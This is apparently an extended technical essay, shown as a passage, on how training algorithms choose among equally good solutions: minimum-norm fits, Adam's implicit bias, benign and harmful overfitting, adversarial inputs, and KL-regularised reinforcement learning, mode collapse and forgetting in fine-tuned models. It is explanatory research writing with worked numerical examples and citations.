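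If the default is zero for both weights, the first solution leaves w₁ at its default and moves the other weight a long way. The last solution moves both weights, but neither very far. Someone who cares about w₁ would call the first solution restrained and the last one disruptive, although both fit the data perfectly and both are minimal in some sense.

Different training algorithms reach these solutions. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which is always w₂ here, so starting from zero it ends at (0, 2.5). Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, regardless of the size of its gradient, so with small enough steps it ends at (5/3, 5/3).

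Adam, a widely used algorithm for training neural networks, divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of that weight's gradient. The gradient for w₂ is always twice the gradient for w₁, so the division makes their steps equal. If Adam starts from zero and converges, it also ends at (5/3, 5/3), apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Adam too leaves a weight unchanged if its gradient is always zero. AdamW, a common variant, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which would slowly pull the third weight from 7 towards zero.

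With more than one example, an algorithm may not find the solution that is smallest by its associated measure. Gunasekar and colleagues fitted three weights to two examples using steepest descent, which takes the most effective step of a given size, with size defined by a chosen measure. When they used a measure between the sum of absolute weights and Euclidean length, the solution depended on the step size. Even with infinitesimal steps, it was not the smallest solution by that measure. Gradient descent's link to Euclidean distance is therefore unusually dependable.

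### Weights that grow without limit

All these solutions are finite because squared error is lowest at a particular prediction and rises if the model overshoots it. Classifiers usually train on a loss with no such minimum. In logistic regression, each example has a label y of +1 or −1, the model classifies it by the sign of w·x, and the loss is ln(1 + e^(−y w·x)). Suppose the data are separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every example correctly. Doubling those weights then lowers the loss on every example, however large they already are. The loss therefore depends on the overall size of the weights, and no finite size minimizes it.

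The growth is slow. For example, a model might have one weight w, one training example with input 1 and label +1, and the simpler loss e^(−w), which behaves like the logistic loss for large w. With very small steps, the weight grows at the rate e^(−w), so if it starts at zero, it equals ln(1 + t) at time t. It reaches 5 at about t = 147 and 10 at about t = 22,000.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result. For any separable dataset, any start and a small enough step size, the weights after t steps are

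w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest list of weights for which yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ is at least 1 on every example, and the remainder ρ(t) grows much more slowly than ln t. The length of w therefore goes to infinity, while its direction settles on that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary between the two classes as far as possible from the closest training examples. It emerges because each example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as the model classifies it more confidently. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples closest to the boundary.

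The null-space argument still applies, because the gradient is still a combination of training inputs. An idle weight that starts at 7 stays at 7, but the other weights eventually grow so large that it hardly affects the direction. In the one-weight example, the growing weight does not exceed 7 until about t = 1,100. The final direction does not depend on the starting weights, but they can still influence the model if training stops early.

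Soudry and colleagues observed similar growth in a convolutional network trained on small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the length of its last layer of weights rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, but the loss on those images more than doubled, from 0.52 to 1.18, because the network was more confident in the mistakes it still made. Its confidence moved towards an extreme because every increase lowered the training loss.

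### What Adam favours, and when

When separable data are fitted with an exponential loss, the weights keep growing and only their direction matters in the end. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, with small enough steps, steepest descent under any measure of weight size maximises the margin under that same measure, wherever it starts. This correspondence fails for squared error. For a single example (1, 2) with a positive label, gradient descent settles on the direction (1, 2), sign descent on (1, 1) and coordinate descent on (0, 1).

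For Adam, the results depend on more details of the training. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proved that a linear classifier trained with Adam reaches the direction with the largest margin relative to its largest weight, as sign descent does. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended this to certain smooth networks in which doubling all the weights multiplies the output by a fixed factor. It also covered Muon, a newer optimiser for which the margin is measured relative to the most that any weight matrix can stretch its input. Both papers assume that the step size shrinks during training. For networks, the proof also assumes that the direction of the weights converges, and it guarantees only that the limit meets the standard conditions for a maximum margin, which points without the maximum margin can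 also meet.

The linear result also assumes that each step uses the whole dataset, but large models are almost never trained that way. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, studied Adam with one example per step. They constructed datasets on which this version of Adam provably reaches the Euclidean maximum-margin direction, as gradient descent does. On ten random examples with 50 weights, per-sample Adam ended up closer to the Euclidean solution than to the solution full-dataset Adam reached. Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, kept its usual bias at every batch size if its momentum was high enough.

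The step-size schedule also matters. *Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) analyses Adam with a constant step size on linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. It proves that for networks more than two layers deep, no convex measure of weight size, other than a constant, describes Adam's solution on every dataset. Adam's running averages settle into proportions that depend on the whole course of training, because late gradients are too small to override early ones. Training on the same two examples from different starting weights can therefore lead to different final directions.

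*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) describes Adam's tendency to keep the largest weight small as holding in various regimes. Someone who expects training to leave a model near its default therefore needs to know the optimiser, batch size and step-size schedule, as well as the objective.

### Why deep networks are harder

The null-space argument also holds approximately for a network so wide that training barely changes each weight, because its output is then close to a linear function of its weights around their starting values. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that theorems about this regime may explain why wide networks converge but not how networks learn new features of the data, which is much of what makes them useful.

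Gradient descent from zero does not always find the smallest solution, even for a single artificial neuron. A ReLU neuron outputs w·x when that is positive and 0 otherwise. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, gave one of these neurons the inputs (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 5, 5), with correct answers 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three whenever s is 0 or less, and the smallest such solution has s = 0. But training from zero with very small steps ends with s at about −0.21.

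The third weight moves because it affects the fit during part of training. Early on, the second weight becomes positive, so the neuron gives a positive output for the third example, where the correct answer is 0. Training reduces that output partly by lowering the third weight. Later the second weight turns negative and the neuron outputs 0 for that example. The third weight's exact value then no longer affects the fit, so it receives no more gradient and stays where it is instead of returning to its default.

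Vardi and Shamir proved that no function of the weights, other than one that is constant away from zero, predicts for every dataset which solution a ReLU neuron will reach. They also proved that if training from zero reaches a perfect fit, the resulting weight vector is at most twice as long as that of the smallest perfect fit. For neurons whose output always increases with w·x, training still ends at the perfect fit nearest its starting point.

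Adding a second layer can remove that limit. In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, Razin and Cohen (2020) considered a table of four numbers in which the data specify three: 1 at the top right, 1 at the bottom left and 0 at the bottom right. Any value at the top left allows a perfect fit. If gradient descent adjusts the four numbers directly, the top-left entry has no gradient and keeps its starting value.

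Razin and Cohen instead trained a linear network, which represents the table as a product of two or more matrices. The table has a and b in its top row and c and d in its bottom row. They proved that, with very small steps and suitably balanced starting matrices, the determinant ad − bc never changes sign. It is positive in about half of random starts, and in those cases ad must stay larger than bc. Training brings b and c towards 1 and d towards 0, so a has to exceed roughly 1/d. When d is 0.01, a is above about 100, and as the error goes to zero, a goes to infinity.

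The top-left entry is flat by the definition based on the best achievable score, and the objective doesn't reward a large value, yet training drives the entry to an extreme. This happens because of how the network represents the table and because training starts from a point where it can't reach the moderate solutions. A preference for small solutions can't explain the result, since every measure of the table's size grows without limit.

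Razin and Cohen suggest that low rank is a better description. A table has rank 1 when its rows are multiples of each other. The table with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01) has rank 1 and comes within 0.01 of all three specified entries. In experiments, the tendency toward low rank helps linear networks fill in missing entries when the true table also has low rank. In the four-number table, this tendency conflicts with keeping the free entry small, though less so as the bottom-right number moves away from zero. If that number is 0.5, the free entry only has to be at least 2, by the same determinant argument.

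## When is fitting noise harmless, and when does it make the solution extreme?

Gradient descent on a linear model stops at the perfect fit nearest its starting weights, but even that fit can be far away. Much of the distance can come from noise, the random error in the answers the model learns from. To fit perfectly, the weights also have to change to reproduce these errors.

Suppose a linear model has two weights, the right value for both is zero, and training starts there. The two training examples have inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and measurement errors have changed their correct answers from 0 to 0.1 and −0.1. The only weights that fit both examples perfectly are (0.1, −2). The second weight has to be large because the inputs are almost identical but the outputs must differ by 0.2.

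Adding a third feature, equal to 0 in the first example and 1 in the second, shrinks the smallest perfect fit to about (0.1, −0.02, −0.2), roughly a ninth of its previous length. The noise and the rule for choosing a fit are the same, but the third feature makes the examples easy to tell apart.

### The peak at one feature per example

In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019), Hastie, Montanari and colleagues calculated the average size of this effect. Their simplest model has n examples, p independent features that each have variance 1, and noise with variance s². The ratio p/n is written as g. The minimum-norm solution fits the data exactly when g is above 1. When g is below 1, an exact fit usually doesn't exist, and the solution is the ordinary least-squares fit.

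As n and p grow, the average squared error that noise adds to predictions on new inputs approaches

s² g/(1 − g) when g is below 1, and

s²/(g − 1) when g is above 1.

Because every feature has a variance of 1, the same formulas give the squared length that noise adds to the weights.

When g > 1, the training inputs span only n of the p directions. Gradient descent starting from zero never moves the weights along the other directions, so it misses the part of the true weights that lies in them. This adds r²(1 − 1/g) to the error, where r² is the squared length of the true weights. The table uses s² = 1 and r² = 4, so a model that always predicts zero has an error of 4.

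| Features per example (g) | Error from noise | Error from lost signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 0.36 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 3.6 | 3.7 |

Near g = 1, the data barely determine the solution. Some combination of features hardly varies across the training examples, so fitting even a little noise requires a huge weight on it. In the terms of *The Zero Pattern of a Design Matrix Drives Multiple Descent* (2026), the smallest singular values of the data approach zero, and solving for the weights divides by them. The noise error is already 9 at g = 0.9, where the model cannot fit the data perfectly, so perfect fitting is not itself the cause of the extreme weights.

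With more features, the model can spread the fit across more weights, so the smallest weight vector that fits the data perfectly gets shorter. As model size grows, error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern researchers call double descent.

On the far side, the model's weights are small and it stays close to its default largely because it has learned little that carries over to new inputs, even though it fits every training example. At g = 10, it recovers a true weight of 1 as 0.1 on average. Its weights have a squared length of about 0.5, compared with 4 for the true weights, and it predicts barely better than a model that always outputs zero.

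A perfect fit can underweight the signal even without noise. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) studies a simplified problem with one informative direction of variance 100 and 50,000 irrelevant directions of variance 1. With 500 examples, the minimum-norm fit gives the informative direction half the weight it should have. Its error is about 0.25, on a scale where always predicting zero scores 1. A predictor designed to overshoot the training answers needs only about 15 examples to do as well.

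More features can also help. Hastie and colleagues studied a case where every feature is a noisy measurement of the same few hidden quantities. In that case, the error can keep falling as features are added, because each one adds information about those quantities.

Neural networks show a similar peak, but *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reports that there is still no complete theory of it. The peak depends on the training method. In *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, Cheng and Spiegel (2026) compared ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a method that averages over many plausible networks, and only gradient descent produced a pronounced peak. On random labels, its loss at the peak was about four times that of the averaged predictor, which stayed close to the loss from assigning equal probability to each of ten classes.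 Averaging plausibly helps because different networks fit the noise in different ways, whereas ordinary training produces only one network.

### Where the noise can go

Real features vary by different amounts. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when a minimum-norm fit to noisy data predicts nearly as well as the best linear rule. They describe the inputs by their variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along a set of perpendicular directions. An error in the weight for a high-variance direction makes predictions much worse, because new inputs differ greatly along it. The same error in a low-variance direction hardly affects predictions.

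Their condition uses two ways of counting the directions that remain after setting aside the k with the highest variance:

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …)

These are called effective ranks. Both equal the number of directions when all the remaining variances are equal, and both are smaller when a few directions dominate. For example, with one direction of variance 1 and ten of variance 0.1, r is 2 and R is about 3.6, although there are eleven directions.

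Let k\* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least some constant times n. This splits the directions into k\* important ones and a long tail of unimportant ones. Bartlett and colleagues proved that, up to constant factors, noise adds an error of

s² (k\*/n + n/R)

where R is the effective rank Rₖ of the tail. The term k\*/n is the usual price of estimating k\* weights from n examples, and n/R is the price of storing the remaining noise in the tail. Overfitting is benign if both approach zero as the data grow, and if r₀/n does too, which keeps the model from losing its signal. The number of unimportant directions must therefore be much larger than the number of examples, and no small group of them may dominate.

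With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1, and a million directions of variance 0.00001, r₀ is 20, k\* is 10 and R is a million. Noise then adds an error of roughly 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 times its variance, and the ten important weights keep about 99 per cent of their proper size. If the tail had the same total variance spread over only 1,000 directions, there would be about one feature per example and the model would be back at the peak. If instead all million directions had a variance of 1, the noise would still do little harm, but almost all of the signal would be lost.

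However, the weights in this example are not small. Barzilai and Shamir calculate that the squared length of the weights that fit the noise is about n s² divided by the total variance of the tail. With s² = 1, that is 1,000/10 = 100. Each of the million weights is only about 0.01 from zero, but together they are a distance of 10 from zero. This has little effect on predictions because a typical new input varies very little along these directions, so the added error is only 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001.

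Such a model can also be unstable. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) points out that replacing a single training example can noticeably change the model, mostly in directions that contribute little to the average error. Two models trained on slightly different data could then predict equally well on typical inputs but disagree on unusual ones.

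Bartlett and colleagues found that, for infinitely many directions with fixed variances, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. If the kth variance is 1/k^1.5, for instance, the variances shrink too fast and overfitting isn't benign. Overfitting is benign for a much wider range of variance patterns when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. *A Transport Geometry of Benign Overfitting* (2026) shows that changing the variances of some directions cannot make benign overfitting harmful unless the number of directions changed is proportional to n.

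### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Strictly, "benign" describes the limit of a series of problems with more and more data, as *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (2026) makes explicit, so no single trained model is benign. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) used that limit in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* to sort learning methods into three regimes.

| Regime | Error with unlimited data | Examples |
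|---|---|---|
| Benign | The best possible | Networks that stop training early |
| Tempered | Worse than the best possible, but better than useless | Copying the answer of the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Infinite in regression, no better than chance in classification | Linear regression at the double-descent peak |

A method that copies the answer of the nearest training example shows how tempered overfitting arises. With enough data, the nearest example is almost identical to the new input, so the two have almost the same correct answer. But the method also copies the noise in the example's recorded answer, and more data doesn't reduce that noise.

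Mallinar and colleagues derived the boundaries between the regimes for kernel regression, which is linear regression on features, often infinitely many, that a formula computes from the input. If the variance of the ith feature shrinks as i^(−α), with α above 1, the error of a perfect fit approaches αs², while the best possible predictor has an error of s². With α = 1.2, fitting the noise leaves the error 20 per cent above the best possible, however much data there is. Variances that shrink much faster than any power of i cause catastrophic overfitting. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, but simulations matched it closely.

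The neural networks tested were tempered when trained to a perfect fit. Some were image classifiers trained to tell animals from vehicles, with some of the training labels deliberately flipped. As the training set grew, their error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero, and it was higher when more labels had been flipped. In a similar experiment on photographs of house numbers, networks whose training was stopped early came close to zero error despite the flipped labels.

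In a simpler experiment, a small network was trained on inputs whose correct answer was always 1, but the training answers had added noise with a variance of 1. The network soon predicted almost as well as possible. Once its training error fell below the noise level, which required fitting the noise, its error on new inputs began to rise.

These experiments used datasets of moderate size at most, so they do not establish what happens in the largest models. They suggest that stopping training early restrains the solution more dependably than fitting all the data and relying on the minimum norm to keep the fitted noise harmless.

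### Other norms and smooth functions

Bartlett and colleagues' condition applies to Euclidean length, but Adam and other modern optimisers can favour solutions that are small by another measure. Barzilai and Shamir extended the theory to many such measures, including the size of the largest weight. Unlike much of the earlier work on these measures, theirs doesn't assume that the inputs follow a bell curve. Overfitting can still be benign if a few directions carry the signal and there are enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise.

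Overfitting can be harmful when the optimiser picks the perfect fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights. Barzilai and Shamir constructed inputs whose features take only two values, one positive and one negative, and used so many features that every pattern of signs across the examples is likely to appear. The chosen fit then behaves as if it minimised the largest training error instead of the average, so a few very noisy examples can determine the solution. With a probability of at least one in five, the excess error is at least s² ln(n)/9, which grows without limit as data are added. Overfitting would have been benign with bell-curve inputs of the same variances, so knowing the variances and which measure the optimiser minimises is not always enough to predict the result.

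Another natural preference is for smooth functions. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, measure smoothness with a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order. They consider every perfect fit whose norm is within a constant factor of the smallest possible. If the labels are noisy and the number of input dimensions is fixed, all these fits have excess error above some positive constant, however much data there is. The theorem covers a limited range of smoothness orders.

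This happens because a smooth function that passes through a wrong answer must also be wrong nearby. More data makes each of these wrong regions smaller but also creates more of them, so together they still fill a fixed share of the input space.

Only a much rougher function can avoid this. Mallinar and colleagues illustrate benign overfitting in one dimension with a curve that follows the true function almost everywhere and jumps to each noisy answer in a narrow spike. Its average error is low because the spikes cover very little of the input range, but inside a spike the error is as large as the noise.

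All this makes it hard to explain good predictions by saying that training prefers simple solutions. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that such explanations get their credibility from an older theory about a different kind of simplicity. Classical results prove that if a learner chooses from a simple *class* of models, its training error is a good guide to its error on new data. In the newer explanations, an *individual* model counts as simple, for example because its weights are small. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem links this kind of simplicity to good predictions.

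The objection is persuasive about simplicity alone. In the table above, the same minimum-norm rule gives a noise error of 10 with 1.1 features per example and 0.11 with ten. Bartlett and colleagues prove a link between the minimum norm and accuracy, but their proof also relies on assumptions about the variances of the data. The same caution presumably applies to policies, whose behaviour may not be moderate even if training has changed the weights as little as possible.

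### Typical inputs and chosen inputs

Benign overfitting means a low *average* error on new inputs from the same source as the training data, but the error on a single input can still be large. In the example with a million unimportant directions, the weights that fit the noise have a length of 10. Moving an input by 0.1 in the direction of those weights changes the prediction by 10 × 0.1 = 1, as much as the typical error in a training answer. That move is about 2 per cent of the length of a typical input. It almost never happens by chance, because inputs normally vary by about 0.003 in that direction, but someone who looks for the worst change will find it.

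Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved a general version. They let an adversary change each new input by a small distance *a* to make the prediction as bad as possible. The resulting squared error is at least the ordinary error plus *a*² times the squared length of the weights. Under the conditions for benign overfitting, and if the noise isn't too small, the ordinary error of the minimum-norm fit goes to zero as the amount of data grows, while its error against the adversary goes to infinity.

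The minimum-norm fit can be longer than the true weights only if it fits noise, because without noise it is the projection of the true weights onto the span of the training inputs. Hao and Zhang also show that, under some further conditions, no strength of ridge penalty keeps error small on both ordinary and adversarially perturbed inputs.

In regression, choosing a different perfect fit does not remove the vulnerability to adversarial inputs. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, derived a lower bound on adversarial error for any method that fits noisy data exactly. The model reproduces every noisy answer, so an adversary can move a new input onto a nearby training example with a bad answer. More data can make this worse by putting more noisy examples within the adversary's reach. Yet some perfect fits are as accurate on average as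 the best methods that don't fit the noise.

Classification tolerates more error, since a prediction can be off by some amount without changing the class. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification* that linear classifiers trained on adversarially altered inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible error against moderate alterations. Ordinary training doesn't include inputs like those an adversary would choose.

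The adversary can be any process that searches for inputs with a high predicted score. A policy that learns to maximise a reward model's output, for example, can find the same directions. Low average error on typical inputs does not guarantee low error on the inputs that such a process selects.

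## Which of many equally rewarded policies does reinforcement learning pick?

The results for linear models use the distance between weights. For policies, KL divergence from the starting policy is a more natural measure because it compares how the two policies behave. When several policies earn the maximum reward, reinforcement learning may or may not end at the nearest one by this measure. This is easiest to determine when the objective penalizes the divergence.

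### The best policy under a KL penalty

Suppose a policy π produces an output y, such as a chatbot's answer or a robot's whole cleaning run, and earns a reward r(y). Its starting version is π₀. With a penalty of strength β, training maximises

Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs. To find the best policy, define

π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. When we put this into the objective, π₀ cancels and leaves

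β ln Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

where KL(π‖π\*) is the divergence of π from π\*. The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence is zero if π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, describes this solution as classical.

Dividing the formula for one output, a, by the formula for another, b, removes Z:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

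If a and b earn the same reward, the exponential is 1 and their odds don't change from the start. So a flat variable keeps its starting distribution among outputs that are alike in everything the reward depends on.

The overall distribution of a flat feature can still change. Suppose a chatbot is rewarded for correct answers and half its answers are correct at the start. If 80 per cent of the correct answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones are formal in tone, 55 per cent are formal overall. After training with a small β, nearly all its answers are correct, so about 80 per cent are formal. Tone is flat because a policy could answer everything correctly in either tone, but the share of formal answers rose because formality was correlated with correctness in the starting policy.

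If the rewards of two outputs differ by D, the penalised optimum multiplies the odds of the higher-reward output over the other by exp(D/β). For D = 0.01, the factor is about 1.1 when β is 0.1, 2.7 when β is 0.01, and 22,000 when β is 0.001. When β is 0.001, an output that starts a thousand times less likely than another needs a reward only 0.007 higher to become equally likely. The exponential also magnifies errors in the reward, which is especially dangerous when very large errors are not rare.

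These odds explain a common complaint about reinforcement learning, that it makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers call it mode collapse when a policy settles on one of several good kinds of output. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the usual objective itself leads to this result. When the penalty is weak, a tiny advantage in reward determines which output the policy favors. When rewards are equal, a correct answer that starts 2,000 times rarer than another stays 2,000 times rarer, even if the penalty is weakened. Their remedy is to raise the reward of good outputs that start out rare. At β = 0.001, the formula implies that a bonus of 0.0076 for the rarer answer would make the two equally likely.

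As β shrinks towards zero, π\* approaches a policy that produces only the outputs with the highest reward, in their starting proportions. Ridge regression similarly approaches the smallest perfect fit as its penalty vanishes. If β is exactly zero, every policy that always earns the highest reward is equally good, whatever the proportions of its outputs. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) warn in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that a policy trained on reward alone may put all its probability on a single response.

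### A careful method and a careless one

Suppose the cleaning robot can either go carefully round the vase or brush carelessly past it. At first, it uses each method half the time. With either method, it earns a reward of 1 if it finishes on schedule, which happens in 60 per cent of careful runs and 90 per cent of careless ones.

First, suppose the robot's own movements determine whether it finishes on schedule, so some careful runs are always quick enough and others are always too slow. The starting policy then divides its probability as follows.

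| | Careful | Careless |
|---|---|---|
| On schedule | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.05 |

A policy earns the full reward if all its runs finish on schedule. The nearest such policy to the starting policy drops the late runs and keeps the others in their original proportions. It is careless in 0.45/0.75 = 60 per cent of runs, only slightly more often than the robot was at the start, and its divergence from the starting policy is 0.29 nats. Other policies that earn the full reward are further away, with a divergence of at least 0.80 nats for one that is always careless and at least 1.20 for one that is always careful.

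Now suppose that success depends on luck, such as whether someone is standing in the hallway. The robot can choose only its method, and the average reward is 0.6 for the careful method and 0.9 for the careless one. The policy with the highest average reward always uses the careless method. With a KL penalty, the odds of using the careless method are exp(0.3/β), so the robot uses it 57 per cent of the time when β is 1 and 95 per cent when β is 0.1.

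Both cases have the same starting behaviour and success rates, but the method is flat in the first and coupled in the second because the policy can control different things in each. A network that cannot predict which careful runs will be quick enough is in much the same position as a robot that depends on luck, so low skill can turn a flat variable into one that the reward pushes to its limit.

### Finding the nearest policy without a penalty

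Many developers now train language models without a KL penalty. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that training still tends towards the optimal policy nearest the starting one, because the policy learns from its own outputs. At each step the policy produces outputs to which it already assigns high probability, and training shifts probability towards the successful ones, so the policy never has to imitate an unfamiliar way of succeeding.

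Their theorem covers a policy that produces one output from a finite set and earns a reward of 0 or 1. The proof treats training as two alternating operations:

1. Discard the unsuccessful outputs and keep the rest in proportion. This gives the nearest distribution that always succeeds.
2. Fit the policy to that distribution as closely as the network allows.

Repeating these operations leads to the optimal policy with the smallest divergence from the starting policy, among those the network can represent. The precise result assumes that the policies form an exponential family containing an optimal policy, and that the fit at every step is either exact or has errors that add up to a finite total.

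Shenfeld and colleagues concede that neural networks do not generally have this geometry. Two of their conditions also conflict if read strictly. They require every policy in the class to give every output some probability, but such a policy can't succeed every time unless every output is a success, so the theorem is best read as describing a limit.

The requirement on the fit matters too. Ordinary training takes one small step towards the successful outputs and then samples again. To see the effect, give the robot one adjustable score for each of the four kinds of run in the table, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores. Let J be the average reward. The exact policy gradient changes each score at the rate

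π(y) (r(y) − J)

Each kind of successful run gains in proportion to its own probability, so the common kind increases its lead over the rare one. Starting from the table, with very small steps, the robot is careless 78 per cent of the time when its success rate reaches 98 per cent, and 83 per cent of the time when it reaches 99 per cent. Both figures are well above the 60 per cent at the nearest optimum. If training continues forever, the robot becomes careless every time, even though successful careful runs earn just as much.

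The natural policy gradient algorithm removes the factor π(y), so the scores change at the rate r(y) − J and successful runs keep their starting proportions. After training for a time t, the odds of any output a against any output b have changed by a factor of exp(t(r(a) − r(b))). The resulting policy is the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/t, so stopping early has the same effect as a KL penalty, which weakens as training continues.

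*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise finds that the logarithm of the odds changes linearly under idealised learning. It attributes collapse to maximising average reward and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. A forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, suggests that the update may be responsible instead and proposes a variant that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. In the robot example, each explanation is right in a different case, because the objective favours carelessness when success depends on luck, but only the form of the update favours it when success depends on the robot's movements.

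### What fine-tuned models forget

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their idea by measuring forgetting, the loss of abilities that a model had before training on a new task. Those abilities are the unspecified variables here, and their default values are the starting policy's performance. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained a robot policy with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can, then checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

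The reinforcement learning runs used a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. The comparison method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In mathematics and chemistry, these examples came from other language models. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while leaving performance on unrelated tests nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

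A smaller experiment, ParityMNIST, let the researchers run hundreds of variations. They trained a small network on images of handwritten digits and of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network answers with a digit, and any digit of the right parity counts as correct, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are equally good answers to a picture of a 4. One of the supervised versions taught the network to always answer 0 for even digits. If a network already spreads its answers evenly over those five, this training moves it by ln 5, or 1.6 nats, with no gain in accuracy.

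In this small experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence from the starting policy explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), whichever training method the researchers used. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent. For the language models, the KL curve explained 71 per cent. A policy's weights can therefore change a lot while its behaviour changes very little, which limits what we can infer about policies from minimum-norm results.

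The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π), which weights each answer by how often the starting policy gives it. The theorem is about the other direction, KL(π‖π₀), which predicted nearly as well, at 93 per cent.

A network trained by reinforcement learning forgot more than one given supervised fine-tuning on "oracle" answers, which were calculated to keep the network as close as possible to its starting policy while being perfectly accurate. Another network, trained to imitate the outputs of a reinforcement-learned one, matched its balance of learning and forgetting. The policy a network ends with thus seems to matter more than the method that produced it.

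In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO, a popular form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same question, raised accuracy by 60.4 points and the average on other tasks by half a point. Removing the KL penalty usually made little difference.

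They explain this as mode-seeking. They describe a model as a mixture of an old mode, which represents earlier knowledge, and a new one for the task. Supervised fine-tuning spreads the policy over all the example answers and can draw probability away from the old mode. Reinforcement learning can move the new mode to its target and leave the old one in place. In their simulations, this held only if the policy had two modes from the start. With a single mode, reinforcement learning forgot more than supervised fine-tuning: it lost 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.64 for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning also began to forget when the target was far from where the new mode started.

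Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between forgetting and KL divergence, with a correlation of 0.52. When Qwen 2.5 1.5B was trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, it had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks. When trained on a larger model's answers, it diverged three times as far but lost only 11.9 points. KL divergence distinguished reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning well, but it did not reliably track differences in forgetting between the two supervised methods.

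Both papers credit on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the policy. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, tested this more directly with distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each next piece of text. This let them change the source of the training texts while holding everything else fixed. Training on the student's own texts did not consistently protect its performance on other tasks. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, mattered far more. At the lower of two rates, average performance on other tasks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, but at a rate five times higher it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points.

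This is good evidence that on-policy data alone does not protect earlier abilities. However, a distilled student has little freedom in what it learns, since the teacher specifies a probability for every possible next step. A reward for correct answers leaves many policies equally good, and *RL's Razor* makes a claim about which of them reinforcement learning picks. The distillation result fits the finding that the final policy matters most, because the student had the same target whoever wrote the texts. The result also means that anyone who expects reinforcement learning to leave other behaviour alone should check the learning rate first.

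### Policies that learn from scratch

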